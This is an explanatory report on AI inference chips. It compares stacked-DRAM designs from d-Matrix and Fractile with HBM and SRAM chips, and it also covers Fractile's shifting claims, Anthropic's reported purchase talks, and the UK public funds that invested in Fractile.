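| Bandwidth | about 150 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 100 TB/s (planned) |
| Energy to move one bit | about 0.05 pJ | about 2.4 pJ | 0.37 pJ |
| Time to read the whole memory | 0.003 ms | 15 ms | 0.32 ms |
| Number needed to hold 405 GB | 810 | 2 | 13 |

SRAM works for small models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a rack of LP30s running Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, at 3,431 tokens per second, about four times as fast as the next-fastest public service. The test favoured the rack, which handled one request at a time while the other services were shared. But an SRAM cell is about ten times as large as a DRAM cell, so a chip can't hold much data. Gemma has only 31 billion weights, while Llama 3 405B has 405 billion and would need 810 LP30s at one byte per weight.

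That many chips would also use a lot of electricity. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) estimates that a tray of eight LP30s needs 3 kilowatts (kW), a Raptor card 844 watts and a Rubin 1,800 watts. Holding Llama 3 405B would therefore take about 300 kW with SRAM, 11 kW with Raptor and 3.6 kW with Rubin. Hadidi, a chip engineer, worked at d-Matrix for part of the time he was writing the paper, though he wrote it independently.

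Purchase prices are harder to compare because d-Matrix has not published any for Raptor. SRAM must be by far the most expensive per gigabyte, given how much silicon it takes up. Stacked DRAM should cost much less than SRAM, but it could cost more or less than HBM. It avoids some of HBM's expensive packaging but needs a custom memory chip that will at first sell in small numbers.

### Why the edge of the chip limits HBM

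HBM connects to the processor through an interposer, a slab of silicon that sits under both and carries the wires between them. These wires have to leave the processor along its edge, which engineers call the shoreline or beachfront, and each HBM stack needs its own stretch of it. Doubling a chip's length and width makes room for four times as many arithmetic circuits but only doubles the length of the edge.

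SemiAnalysis describes an HBM4 stack from Samsung with 36 GB of memory and 2,048 data pins. Rubin's 288 GB is the capacity of eight such stacks, which have 16,384 pins in total. Each pin has to carry about 9.4 billion bits per second for the eight stacks to reach a combined 19.2 TB/s.

Sending signals that fast over a centimetre or so requires special transmitters and receivers, which use a lot of power. Fast memory interfaces already take 40% or more of a chip's power budget, according to *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial at the computer architecture conference ISCA.

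d-Matrix puts the practical ceiling for HBM4 at about 20 TB/s per package. This ceiling will rise. Woo and colleagues give 4.1 TB/s per stack for the next version, HBM4E, and d-Matrix itself says a package has room for 8 to 16 stacks, so 16 of the new ones could provide 66 TB/s. However, at 2.4 pJ per bit, moving that much data would take about 1.3 kW. HBM can keep getting faster, but power is likely to become a problem before it matches the bandwidth planned for Raptor.

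A memory chip bonded to the processor can connect across the processor's whole face. Raptor's connections are 36 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) apart, which allows about 770 per square millimetre. Its published layout suggests that each card has about 1.6 million data connections, 96 times the number of HBM pins on Rubin. d-Matrix's *March Newsletter* (2026) claims a similar ratio, with 100 times as many vertical connections as HBM4.

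Because Raptor has so many connections, each one can be slow. To reach 100 TB/s, each needs to carry only about 500 million bits per second, around a twentieth of the rate of Rubin's pins. The signals also travel a much shorter distance, so Raptor doesn't need the special transmitters.

### How the two chips fit together

Each Raptor unit consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon: a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and a custom DRAM die. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the logic die on N4, one of its 4-nanometre processes. Each die has its circuits on one side, and d-Matrix joins the two with those sides facing each other. The logic die goes on top, where it can touch the cooling plate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) article on Raptor, the DRAM die underneath also serves as an interposer, carrying signals to the rest of the system through vertical wires in the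 silicon.

Other designs pack the connections much more tightly. Hybrid bonding, which directly fuses the copper contacts of two dies, can space them 3 microns apart, or about 110,000 per square millimetre, according to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026). d-Matrix describes its coarser method as proven, cheap and suitable for high volumes, so it has apparently accepted lower density to make the chip easier to manufacture.

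DRAM is organised into banks, each a grid of cells. To read a weight, the logic die signals a bank to open the row that contains it, which copies the row into a set of amplifiers. The bank then selects 32 bytes from the open row and sends them straight up to the logic die.

In HBM, the same data would have to travel sideways across the DRAM die to a group of vertical wires, down to the bottom of the stack, along the interposer and across the processor. In slides from a January workshop, posted on a Stanford (2026) website, Ralph Wittig of the American chip company AMD says that moving data, mostly horizontally, can use up to 90% of HBM's power.

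Stacking does little to shorten the wait for the first byte, because the DRAM bank still has to open the row that holds the data. DRAM takes about 18 to 38 nanoseconds to produce data, according to Woo and colleagues, while d-Matrix gives about 1 nanosecond for SRAM. This delay matters less than bandwidth for inference, because the chip reads the weights in a known order and can fetch them early.

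Designing the memory and the logic together avoids wasting bandwidth. Each DRAM die in Raptor has 256 memory channels, and each channel's three banks together deliver 96 bytes per read, but the arithmetic units take data in pieces of 128 bytes. Using two reads to fetch one piece would deliver 192 bytes and waste 64, a third of the bandwidth. d-Matrix therefore arranges the data so that four reads, or 384 bytes, fill exactly three pieces.

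The software has to suit the memory too. A bank can have only one row open at a time, so a program that keeps jumping between rows spends much of its time opening and closing them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TileDRAM*, simulated a GPU-like processor with stacked DRAM running parts of mixture-of-experts models. With an ordinary data layout, 76% of requests needed a different row from the one that was open. Arranging the data to suit the order of the reads cut this to 15% and made the programs 1.77 times as fast on average, on the same hardware. A stacked chip with excellent theoretical bandwidth could therefore lose nearly half the benefit because of its software.

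### What has d-Matrix measured?

The most important measured figure is the energy per bit, which d-Matrix's chief technology officer, Sudeep Bhoja, put at 0.37 pJ at Hot Chips, calling it "a measured number" from working silicon. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) reports that d-Matrix builds a test chip for each risky technology before using it in a product, and that Pavehawk is its test chip for stacked DRAM. Bhoja's slides at the January workshop gave 0.35 pJ for a test chip, and d-Matrix's *Going Vertical* (2026) reported about 0.4 pJ for Pavehawk in the worst conditions the company had tried.

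These measurements come from d-Matrix itself, but other groups' figures suggest they are plausible. Wittig's slides give about 0.2 pJ per bit for hybrid bonding and 3.5 pJ for HBM. *Tasa* (2025) cites 0.88 pJ per bit for SeDRAM, an earlier DRAM bonded to logic, making SeDRAM about four times as energy-efficient as HBM3.

Reaching 100 TB/s would take a lot of power even at Raptor's low energy per bit:

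100 × 10¹² bytes per second × 8 bits per byte × 0.37 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 296 watts

With HBM at 2.4 pJ per bit, the same bandwidth would take 1,920 watts.

d-Matrix also claims a 13.5-fold efficiency advantage over HBM4, which looks too generous. It compares 2.96 milliwatts per GB/s for Raptor with 40 for HBM4. The Raptor figure is just 0.37 pJ per bit in different units, so it covers only the link between the dies. The HBM4 figure works out at 5 pJ per bit, the top of d-Matrix's range for a whole HBM4 system. With its own figure of 2.4 pJ for HBM4, the advantage is 6.5-fold.

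The link figure leaves out the energy used to read the cells. In an HBM2 system that Woo and colleagues analysed, the DRAM core used 37% of the memory power, and moving data to the processor used the rest. Even a link that used no energy would have cut that system's memory power by less than two-thirds. A custom DRAM die may save more, because its internal wires can be shorter too.

Raptor's 100 TB/s figure is a design specification, and all the performance figures d-Matrix showed at Hot Chips are projections, according to Tom's Hardware. They include 988 tokens per second per user when running Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, at a context length of a million tokens. HotHardware noted that d-Matrix did not seem to have given a live demonstration.

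### How much faster would a model run?

A paper by d-Matrix and the University of British Columbia, also presented at ISCA 2026, projects about 4.7 times as much output per card as HBM-based designs. That is close to Raptor's 5.2-fold bandwidth advantage over Rubin.

The gain for a single user could be much smaller. A rack of 72 Raptor cards would have a combined bandwidth of 7,200 TB/s, five times that of a rack of Rubins, and could read Llama 3 405B's weights in 0.06 milliseconds instead of 0.29. But if combining the chips' results still takes 0.57 milliseconds per token, the Raptor rack could reach only about 1,600 tokens per second, about a third more than the Rubin rack's 1,170.

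Stacked memory helps much more when many people share the rack. Suppose each user has 64,000 tokens of context, which takes 15.75 GB of cache, and the operator fills all the memory:

| | 72 Rubins | 72 Raptor cards |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 20.7 TB | 2.3 TB |
| Users | about 1,290 | about 120 |
| Time per token | 15.6 ms | 0.89 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 64 | about 1,100 |
| Tokens per second in total | about 83,000 | about 135,000 |

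On these assumptions, a Raptor rack would give each user 17 times the speed and still produce more tokens in total. This is the best argument for stacked DRAM, because the main problem with fast answers on today's chips is their cost. Both columns are upper limits that real systems would not reach, and they assume that Raptor's chips communicate as quickly as Nvidia's and that arithmetic never becomes the bottleneck. They also exclude the work of processing users' prompts.

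Including the prompts can change the result. Hadidi modelled complete systems, each limited to 128 kW, that had to read prompts of 32,000 tokens and then write about 1,000 tokens at 20 per second or faster. Of the four types of chip available, the model's solution used GPUs and a design based on Google's AI chips, not stacked DRAM or SRAM. This is probably because reading prompts took 38% to 85% of the power, and that work needs arithmetic more than bandwidth. Faster chips also have little advantage when the target is only 20 tokens per second. But when he modelled only the writing of the answer, doubling the memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39% to 49%, while doubling the computing speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

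An operator might therefore use GPUs to read prompts and stacked-memory chips to write answers. d-Matrix is planning for this and has adopted Nvidia's rack technology so that its chips can work alongside Nvidia's. If customers use stacked chips this way, Fractile could sell many without replacing Nvidia.

### What can go wrong?

DRAM cells lose their charge faster when they are hot. According to d-Matrix, its DRAM holds data for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 milliseconds at 105°C, the temperature Raptor's memory has to tolerate. The chip therefore has to refresh its memory eight times as often, and a bank can't deliver data while it is refreshing. d-Matrix gave each bank far fewer rows than usual so that a full refresh is quick. It says this limits the loss of bandwidth to 1.37%.

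Heat also limits how much arithmetic the logic die can do. d-Matrix says liquid cooling can handle about 0.5 watts per square millimetre in a design with one layer of DRAM and the logic on top. *DeepStack* (2026) used simulation to search for the best stacked designs and discarded those that would overheat. Its highest-output designs stayed below 0.8 watts per square millimetre. More layers of DRAM would hold more data but make it harder for heat to escape. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) includes temperature in its roofline model because a stacked chip's bandwidth can depend on how hot it is.

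Stacking can lower yield, the share of finished chips that work. Some dies always come out of the factory with defects, and once two dies are bonded, a fault in one can ruin both. If a tenth of dies were bad and nobody tested them before bonding, 19% of two-die stacks and 41% of five-die stacks would fail. Manufacturers do test dies first, but testing misses some faults and bonding can add new ones.

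Raptor's DRAM die has 840 banks. If 1% of banks were faulty, a die would have about eight bad ones on average, and fewer than one die in 4,000 would have none. d-Matrix therefore made 72 of the banks spares and added switches that let the chip skip a faulty bank. The spares take up about 9% of the memory, but this is much cheaper than throwing away finished stacks.

A Raptor card holds a ninth as much data as a Rubin, so a large model has to be spread over many cards. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB of the 2.3 TB in a 72-card rack. That leaves 0.9 TB for KV caches, about what d-Matrix says 64 users with a million tokens each could need. A larger model, or more users, would need a second rack. HotHardware reports that the design could use up to four layers of DRAM, which would add capacity, but the version d-Matrix described in detail has one.

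A chip designer can order a custom logic die from TSMC, but needs a willing memory manufacturer to make a custom DRAM die. d-Matrix would not say who makes Raptor's DRAM die. At the January workshop, Hoshik Kim, who leads memory systems research at the South Korean manufacturer SK hynix, listed a "chicken-and-egg problem" and the choice between custom and standard memory among the under-appreciated challenges. Manufacturers want to see large orders before they develop a new kind of memory, but customers want to see the memory before they place large orders.

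A memory shortage also makes the timing bad. Woo and colleagues cite an estimate that the shortage would raise prices of server memory modules by 300% in the year to mid-2026. When manufacturers can sell all the standard memory they make at such prices, a start-up has to offer them a lot to get factory space for an unproven design.

### What has Fractile disclosed about its own design?

Fractile has disclosed far less than d-Matrix. In the November post quoted by Evertiq, it described a "uniquely close co-design of DRAM and logic stacked in 3D". It claimed radically better bandwidth and speed than HBM, and enough capacity to run the world's largest models with long contexts. Phil Chambers of Balderton said the DRAM is stacked directly on top of the logic.

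Neither of them gave any numbers. The announcement has no figures for bandwidth, capacity, energy per bit or power, and does not mention how many layers of DRAM the chip has or how Fractile bonds them. Raptor's figures can't fill these gaps because they only show what one company thinks it can build with a similar idea, and Fractile's chip could be better or worse.

If Chambers was being literal, Fractile's DRAM would sit on top of the logic, the reverse of Raptor. Heat from the logic would then have to pass through the DRAM to reach a cooler on top, or leave through the underside. But people use such phrases loosely. In March, d-Matrix itself wrote about adding DRAM on top of its processor, even though Raptor's DRAM is underneath.

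Fractile's claim about capacity is the most interesting, because capacity is one of Raptor's main weaknesses. Fractile could add memory by stacking several layers of DRAM on each chip, but this makes heat and yield harder to manage. It could also spread each model over many chips, but this adds communication time. Fractile may have found a better method, but it has not described one.

Hadidi's model predicts that Fractile's chip will produce 3.7 times as much output per kilowatt as Raptor. However, he lists the chip as speculative and used projected specifications for it, so the prediction depends on how accurate those specifications are.

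## What has Fractile shown so far, and who wants its chips?

Fractile appears to have made small test chips, but it has not yet published a benchmark of a chip running a large AI model. Most of what it has made public is descriptions and predictions. Since 2024, it has replaced the design it launched with and reduced the speed-up it promises from a hundredfold to tenfold.

### Did the design change?

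In July 2024 Fractile planned to use in-memory computing, in which circuits built into the memory do the multiplication, so the weights don't have to be moved. Fractile said in its launch announcement, which Semiconductor Digest printed, that novel circuits would handle 99.99% of the operations in inference. Goodwin told Kahn that this went further than Groq, whose chips put SRAM next to the arithmetic circuits but keep the two separate.

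Later that year the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, gave Fractile an award to test an analogue version of the idea, Data Phoenix reported. Analogue circuits add numbers as electric currents or charges, which can save energy but introduces small errors. Fractile therefore had public money about two years before Sovereign AI invested, though for a different design.

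In early 2025 Goodwin told Flaherty that SRAM cells made up "a good portion" of the test chips and products Fractile was building. By May 2026 he had told the Wall Street Journal that the chip used neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM, according to SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026). In November Fractile announced that it was stacking DRAM and logic.

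The May and November descriptions fit together, because stacked DRAM is neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM. Fractile probably just disclosed more in November. But what Goodwin said in 2025 conflicts with what he said in May 2026, so the design itself must have changed in the 15 months or so between. (Nearly every processor has some SRAM for the data it is working on, so he presumably meant that the chip doesn't keep the model's weights there.)

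Fractile's statements about manufacturing also suggest that its design has changed. In 2024 it said its technology was fully compatible with unmodified foundry processes. By May 2026, according to Tech.eu, its work included "foundry process innovation", which makes sense for a company that now has to join custom DRAM to its logic.

News reports continued to describe Fractile's earlier design in 2026. Total Telecom described a design based on on-chip memory in February. In May, The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy DRAM-less AI inference chips* both described an SRAM design. They probably relied on older material, since Tom's Hardware cites Goodwin's 2024 interview with Kahn.

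Goodwin's remarks to Flaherty suggest a reason for the switch. He complained that silicon had become much more expensive per square millimetre while SRAM cells were no longer shrinking much. Large models would have needed a lot of that silicon.

Changing the design may well have been the right decision, but it makes the older evidence less useful. The 2024 simulations modelled the original design, and any test chips from 2025 probably used it too. Engineers could still learn something from those chips about the arithmetic circuits, if Fractile kept those circuits in the new design. The chips can't show that the company can bond DRAM to logic, keep the stack cool and read from it at full speed.

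### What happened to the hundredfold speed-up?

Goodwin told Kahn in July 2024 that Fractile could run a language model 100 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. But in its launch announcement, the company called these numbers "initial targets", along with 20 times the performance per watt of other systems. Total Telecom repeated the hundredfold speed claim in February 2026.

In May 2026, Converge Digest found a smaller speed-up in Fractile's public materials, 25-fold at a tenth of the cost. Goodwin's target that month was to go from 40 tokens per second to 1,200, a 30-fold increase. Stanciuc reports that in November Goodwin claimed a speed-up of up to 10-fold.

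| Date | Claim | Made by | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100× faster, 10× cheaper | Goodwin | Nvidia GPUs, model not stated | simulation |
| May 2026 | up to 25× faster, a tenth of the cost | Fractile's materials | "existing hardware" | not stated |
| May 2026 | 1,200 tokens per second (30× faster) | Goodwin | existing chips at about 40 | a goal |
| November 2026 | up to 10× faster | Goodwin | not stated | not stated; no production chip yet |

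Faster competing chips could explain much of the decline in Goodwin's forecast. Rubin has 5.7 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, a leading Nvidia GPU in July 2024. If speed rises in line with bandwidth, a chip 100 times as fast as an H100 is only about 17 times as fast as a Rubin. His forecast has therefore fallen by about 40% if he now compares his chip with Rubin, or by 90% if he still compares it with older GPUs.

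The baseline also determines whether a tenfold speed-up is impressive. Ten times 40 tokens per second is 400, roughly what one Rubin could in theory give a single user of the hypothetical model with 40 GB of active weights. Ten times the theoretical maximum for a full Rubin rack running Llama 3 405B would be almost 12,000 tokens per second, more than Davies and colleagues expect from better hardware alone. Goodwin may mean ten times the speed at the same cost, which would be very valuable, but he has not said so. Tabahriti reports that Fractile still says its chips will cut energy use and costs, but the November claim no longer includes the tenfold saving.

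Lower targets can be a good sign if engineers are replacing guesses with calculations. d-Matrix has also lowered its target for Raptor. In August 2025 it was aiming for ten times the memory bandwidth of HBM4, according to SiliconANGLE, but a year later it planned about five times.

### How close is the first chip?

A new chip goes through roughly these steps before customers can buy it in quantity:

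1. Engineers choose an architecture and simulate it. Fractile had simulated its original design by July 2024.
2. They make small test chips to try out the risky parts. Goodwin told Flaherty in early 2025 that Fractile had several planned for that year, with a tape-out the following month. The Next Web mentions "small-silicon" results in May 2026.
3. They tape out the commercial chip. This was still ahead in May 2026, and Fractile has not announced it since.
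4. The factory makes the first samples, called first silicon, and engineers test them. For a stacked chip, someone also has to bond the memory to the logic.
5. Programmers get the software working on the real chip. They usually start years earlier, using simulators.
6. Customers try out complete systems in their own data centres.
7. The foundry and its partners start volume production. Fractile's investors expect this to build up in the second half of 2027.

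Fractile is probably somewhere around the third step. Nexithon Technologies reported in mid-November that no production silicon existed yet.

Total Telecom reported in February that Fractile aimed to have its chip fabricated in the second half of 2026. That fits a 2027 launch, because making the first samples usually takes months and testing them takes months more. In early 2025, Goodwin already expected to send a chip out by the end of 2026 and ship a product in 2027, according to GIXtools' *Startup Fractile tackles AI inference bottlenecks with new chip design*, a repost of a Network World article. The 2026 date that Computer Weekly reported was therefore probably for a finished design or first samples, and the launch has not slipped.

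However, the schedule leaves little room for error. If Fractile tapes out at the end of 2026, it will probably get its first samples in spring 2027 and have only a few months to test them before production is due to increase. If it finds a serious fault, it would have to correct the design and send it back to the factory, which could push volume production into 2028. First-generation chips often need at least one such correction, and this one combines a new processor with a new kind of memory.

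A lack of manufacturing capacity could also cause a delay. Nexithon Technologies notes that Fractile has not named a foundry or a packaging partner (the company that would join the dies and mount them). Chip companies often keep such deals private, so Fractile may have both. But the research firm Sacra warns in its company profile, *Fractile*, that the chip could be ready before Fractile has secured the capacity to make it in volume, partly because Nvidia has signed multi-year deals with memory suppliers.

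Fractile's software seems further along than its hardware. The company has a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip. According to Sacra, Fractile's software works with PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, popular programs for building and serving AI models, and includes a simulator that lets programmers start work before they have a chip. This should shorten the work after the first chips arrive, though a simulator can't show how fast the real memory will be.

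The project has become much more expensive than Goodwin expected. In early 2025 he said building the full hardware and software would take more than 100 people and more than $25 million, and Fractile has now raised about 40 times that amount.

### Is Anthropic a customer?

Anthropic probably has a preliminary agreement to buy Fractile's chips, but neither company has confirmed one. News organisations have reported three different stages of the relationship, all from anonymous sources.

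At the start of May, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Buy AI Chips From U.K. Startup* (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently been in talks to buy chips from Fractile. Its sources were two people who had spoken to Fractile's leaders, so at least some of the information was probably second-hand. The report did not give the size of a possible deal, according to DigitalToday. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) reported that the talks could still fall through and that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment.

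In August, Bloomberg's sources described an initial agreement for Anthropic to buy about $250 million of Fractile's chips, to be ready for use in 2027. *A British AI-chip startup is raising at $6.5bn after an Anthropic deal* (Dina, 2026) adds that Fractile intended to expand the contract, though the companies had not agreed how large it could become. Both companies declined to comment.

In November, Stanciuc relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had expressed interest in becoming an early customer. This sounds weaker than the initial deal Bloomberg had reported three months earlier. The deal may have shrunk or stalled, or the two outlets' sources may have known different things. The most likely explanation is that the agreement depends on the chips working, which would be a sensible condition when ordering a chip that doesn't exist yet. Sources could fairly describe such an agreement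 as either an initial deal or an expression of interest.

The $250 million order is small for Anthropic. The Information put Anthropic's projected spending on servers and chips at tens of billions of dollars a year, so the order is around 1% of one year's total. It would let Anthropic try a new kind of chip and give it some extra bargaining power with its existing suppliers, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic has also explored designing its own chips, The Next Web reports. For Fractile, the order is worth more than the company raised in its Series B.

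Anthropic has a commercial reason to want faster chips. Sid Sheth, d-Matrix's chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that providers charge up to ten times as much for fast tokens as for standard ones, and gave the fast mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as an example. Sheth sells chips for fast inference, so he has an interest in promoting this market, but the price difference shows that some customers will pay more for faster responses.

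The only other potential buyer to have come forward publicly is the British government, which has promised to buy new British inference chips.

### Who already sells fast inference?

When Fractile launched in 2024, it argued mainly that GPUs were badly suited to inference. Nvidia still has about 85% of the AI chip market, according to Sacra, but it now sells a specialised inference chip as well. Several smaller companies also have products in use.

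| Company | Product | Where it keeps the weights | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | HBM | shipping in volume |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPX | SRAM | launched |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | SRAM | in use through a public service and Amazon's cloud |
| d-Matrix | Corsair | mainly SRAM | in full production since June 2026 |
| d-Matrix | Raptor | stacked DRAM | launch planned for 2027 |
| Fractile | first chip | stacked DRAM | launch planned for 2027 |

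The Groq 3 LPX came out of a December 2025 deal between Nvidia and Groq. Tom's Hardware calls the deal a $20 billion acquisition, while Nexithon Technologies and Sacra describe it as a licence for Groq's technology, though Sacra dates it to June 2026. A licence is more likely, because Sacra still lists Groq as a separate company with its own cloud service.

Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, with room for far more SRAM than an ordinary chip. The company claims its chip runs models up to 15 times as fast as GPUs. Etched, another American start-up, is building a chip called Sohu that can run only transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Specialising in this way should make Sohu efficient, but the chip could become obsolete if developers move to a different type of network.

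d-Matrix is the closest rival, because Raptor uses the same basic idea as Fractile's chip and has the same launch year. It also has customers already. Corsair is shipping to large cloud companies, so d-Matrix has experience of getting its hardware approved for their data centres. Fractile has yet to go through that process.

Some of Fractile's biggest potential customers are also competitors. Google and Amazon design their own inference chips, and OpenAI was reportedly working on one with Broadcom in May. Fractile could lose sales to these chips even if they are no better than its own, because their owners can install them without relying on a new supplier.

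### What would Fractile have to beat in 2027?

Fractile's rivals now look able to reach its target of 1,200 tokens per second. Nvidia's Groq-based rack has already passed it with a small model, and d-Matrix expects Raptor to come fairly close with a very large one. Fractile will need to reach high speeds on large models with long contexts, at a price that lets operators offer those speeds to many users. It also has to beat whatever Nvidia is selling by then, which may be better than today's Rubin.

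The public benchmark InferenceX could test this. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs it, measures how many tokens per second each user gets and how many each GPU produces in total. Operators can raise one by lowering the other, so each system's results form a curve. Nvidia has promised to submit verifiable results for its Rubin racks, and AMD has promised results for its next system.

If Fractile submitted its chip, the curves would give its claims a clear meaning. Suppose a Rubin rack can give each user 100 tokens per second at a cost of $1 per million tokens. Ten times faster would then mean 1,000 tokens per second for each user at the same cost, and ten times cheaper would mean 100 tokens per second at 10 cents per million tokens. A company that published only its best speed, or only its lowest cost, could hide a poor result on the other measure.

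The test should compare whole systems by cost and electricity used, because chips differ too much in size and price for output per chip to be a fair comparison. It should also use the same large model with the same number of bits per weight, include long contexts, and check that the answers are equally good. Someone outside Fractile should run it on hardware that customers can buy.

Anthropic's next order would be almost as informative. If Anthropic runs its models on the first chips and then buys several billion dollars' worth, the chips probably work well and are competitively priced.

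## How do Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank invest?

Sovereign AI is a new government fund that chooses companies itself and usually invests up to £10 million in each. The British Business Bank is older and much larger, and it puts most of its venture money into private funds, which choose the companies. Neither has disclosed what it paid for its Fractile shares. Based on their usual investment limits, the two together probably own about 1% of the company or less.

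### Who runs Sovereign AI?

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. Its investment committee makes decisions free from political interference, according to *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. James Wise chairs the fund, and Sovereign AI lists Suzanne Ashman as managing partner.

Travers Smith describes Wise as a partner at Balderton, the London venture firm that also invested in Fractile's Series C. The public fund and its chair's firm therefore bought shares in the same round. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Any experienced venture investor will have ties to some companies that such a fund wants to back, and American firms led the round, not Balderton. But a chair in this position would normally stay out of the decision, and it is unclear whether Wise did.

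In July 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had launched the fund. Responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the expanded business department took over semiconductors and AI growth and investment.

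Sovereign AI isn't in the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, though the business department seems the natural home for a fund that buys shares. Both departments are named on the Fractile announcement, and Narayan is a minister in both.

### What does Sovereign AI offer companies?

Sovereign AI's website promises equity investment of up to £10 million on "market terms", plus several things that a private investor can't easily provide:

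- **Computing time.** A company can get up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers for free. That is enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks.
- **Visas.** Mishcon de Reya reports that the government promises decisions within one working day and up to 10 free visas for research staff.
- **Research contracts.** These are worth up to £5 million each and last one to two years, with £96 million available in total, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. The company keeps the intellectual property, and the government expects to keep the right to use what it paid for.
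- **Grants.** In its first months the fund offered $1.3 million to $12 million for valuable datasets and automated laboratories, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*.

The fund also pays the legal fees of foreign start-ups that want to become British companies. Fractile has plenty of cash and needs to hire chip engineers, so quick visas could help it more than the fund's money.

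In return for this help, the fund can take a right of first refusal, which lets it claim shares in a company's next funding round before the company offers them to anyone else. It had signed five such deals by early May. These deals let the fund give a very young company computing time, see how the company uses it, and decide later whether to invest.

Companies need a meaningful presence in Britain when Sovereign AI invests in them, but they don't have to stay there, Travers Smith notes. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) explains that this presence can mean their founders, their leadership, their operating headquarters or a large share of their staff. Fractile easily meets this requirement, as would a company that kept its headquarters in London but moved most of its engineers to California.

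### Which companies has it backed?

The fund's first equity investment was in Callosum, which is building AI infrastructure. By the start of August 2026, the fund was supporting 11 companies. It had bought shares in five of them and given the rest only other help, such as computing time. Fractile is therefore at least its sixth equity investment. The fund has also backed Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, who used to head reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind (Sovereign AI, 2026).

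The fifth equity investment was in Olix, a direct competitor of Fractile. Olix also designs inference chips and has offices in London and Bristol, but it plans to divide the work of running a model among several specialised chips. Backing both companies improves the fund's chance of owning part of a successful British chip company, since one design might work where the other fails. If both designs work, the companies will compete for the same customers and engineers.

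Neither company looks much like the early-stage start-ups that the fund mainly talks about. A £10 million investment would buy a fifth of a start-up worth £50 million, including the new cash, and give the fund real influence over it, but the same amount buys only about a five-hundredth of Fractile. The fund is also too small to lead a round like Fractile's. By comparison, the European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund will have €5 billion and is supposed to lead rounds with investments of €100 million or more, according to Travers Smith.

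### What did the Budget add?

Two weeks before the Fractile announcement, the Chancellor, John Healey, gave Sovereign AI another £60 million to invest directly in promising British AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the money on 24 October. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), Healey confirmed it in the Budget on 28 October as part of a package worth more than £700 million. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got twice as much as Sovereign AI.

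The increase brings the fund's announced money to £560 million, a rise of 12%. The extra money probably didn't pay for the Fractile shares, because Fractile had apparently sold the whole round by 23 October, the day before the Treasury announced the increase. Sovereign AI must therefore have used money from its original £500 million, unless it bought its shares later than the other investors.

### What is the British Business Bank?

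The government set up the British Business Bank in November 2014 and owns all of it, though it takes no deposits and isn't legally a bank. It aims to make it easier for smaller businesses to raise money, so that they can grow without leaving Britain. In June 2025 the government raised the bank's financial capacity to £25.6 billion, enough to invest about £2.5 billion a year, according to the OECD.

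The British Business Bank says about £2 billion a year of this should go into venture capital, with roughly £400 million spent directly on company shares and the rest going through funds. At that rate, the Bank's direct investments would equal Sovereign AI's original budget in 15 months.

When the Bank invests through a fund, it promises a sum to a private manager, who draws on the money over several years and chooses the companies. The manager charges fees and usually keeps part of any profit, and the Bank shares the rest with the fund's other investors. The Bank gets access to the manager's expertise and spreads its money over many companies, but has little say in which ones. In October 2026 it put £180 million into six AI and deeptech funds, according to Tech.eu's *British Business Bank invests £180M across AI and deeptech funds* (2026).

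The Bank's largest planned commitment is up to £150 million for a UK fund run by Playground Global, a Californian venture firm that specialises in hardware and other advanced technology. The deal still depended on due diligence and legal negotiations when the Bank announced it in *Silicon Valley deeptech VC Playground Global to launch in the UK*. The fund would focus on British companies turning proven technology into products, especially hardware companies, which need a lot of money over a long period.

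Playground already owns part of d-Matrix, Fractile's main competitor. The Bank presumably wouldn't acquire a stake in d-Matrix, because its money would go into a new fund for British companies. But it would be paying a manager who profits if d-Matrix does well.

### How does the Bank choose companies to buy directly?

The Bank made its first direct investment in 2020, in the data company Quantexa. By the summer of 2026 its direct investments totalled more than £600 million in over 50 companies, up from £290 million the previous October. It expects to add 14 to 18 companies a year. It typically starts with £10 million to £40 million in each and invests up to £75 million in total if a company does well. It has exceeded these amounts, committing £100 million to Oxford Quantum Circuits in June 2026.

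The Bank told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that it was starting to invest directly in companies it already knew through its funds. Fractile fits this pattern because the Bank had already invested in it indirectly through Kindred Capital, which co-led the seed round. Fractile's latest round was also the kind the Bank most wants to support. Leandros Kalisperas, the Bank's chief investment officer, says in ICAEW's *a busier business bank* that the problem for British companies is in later rounds, from Series C onwards.

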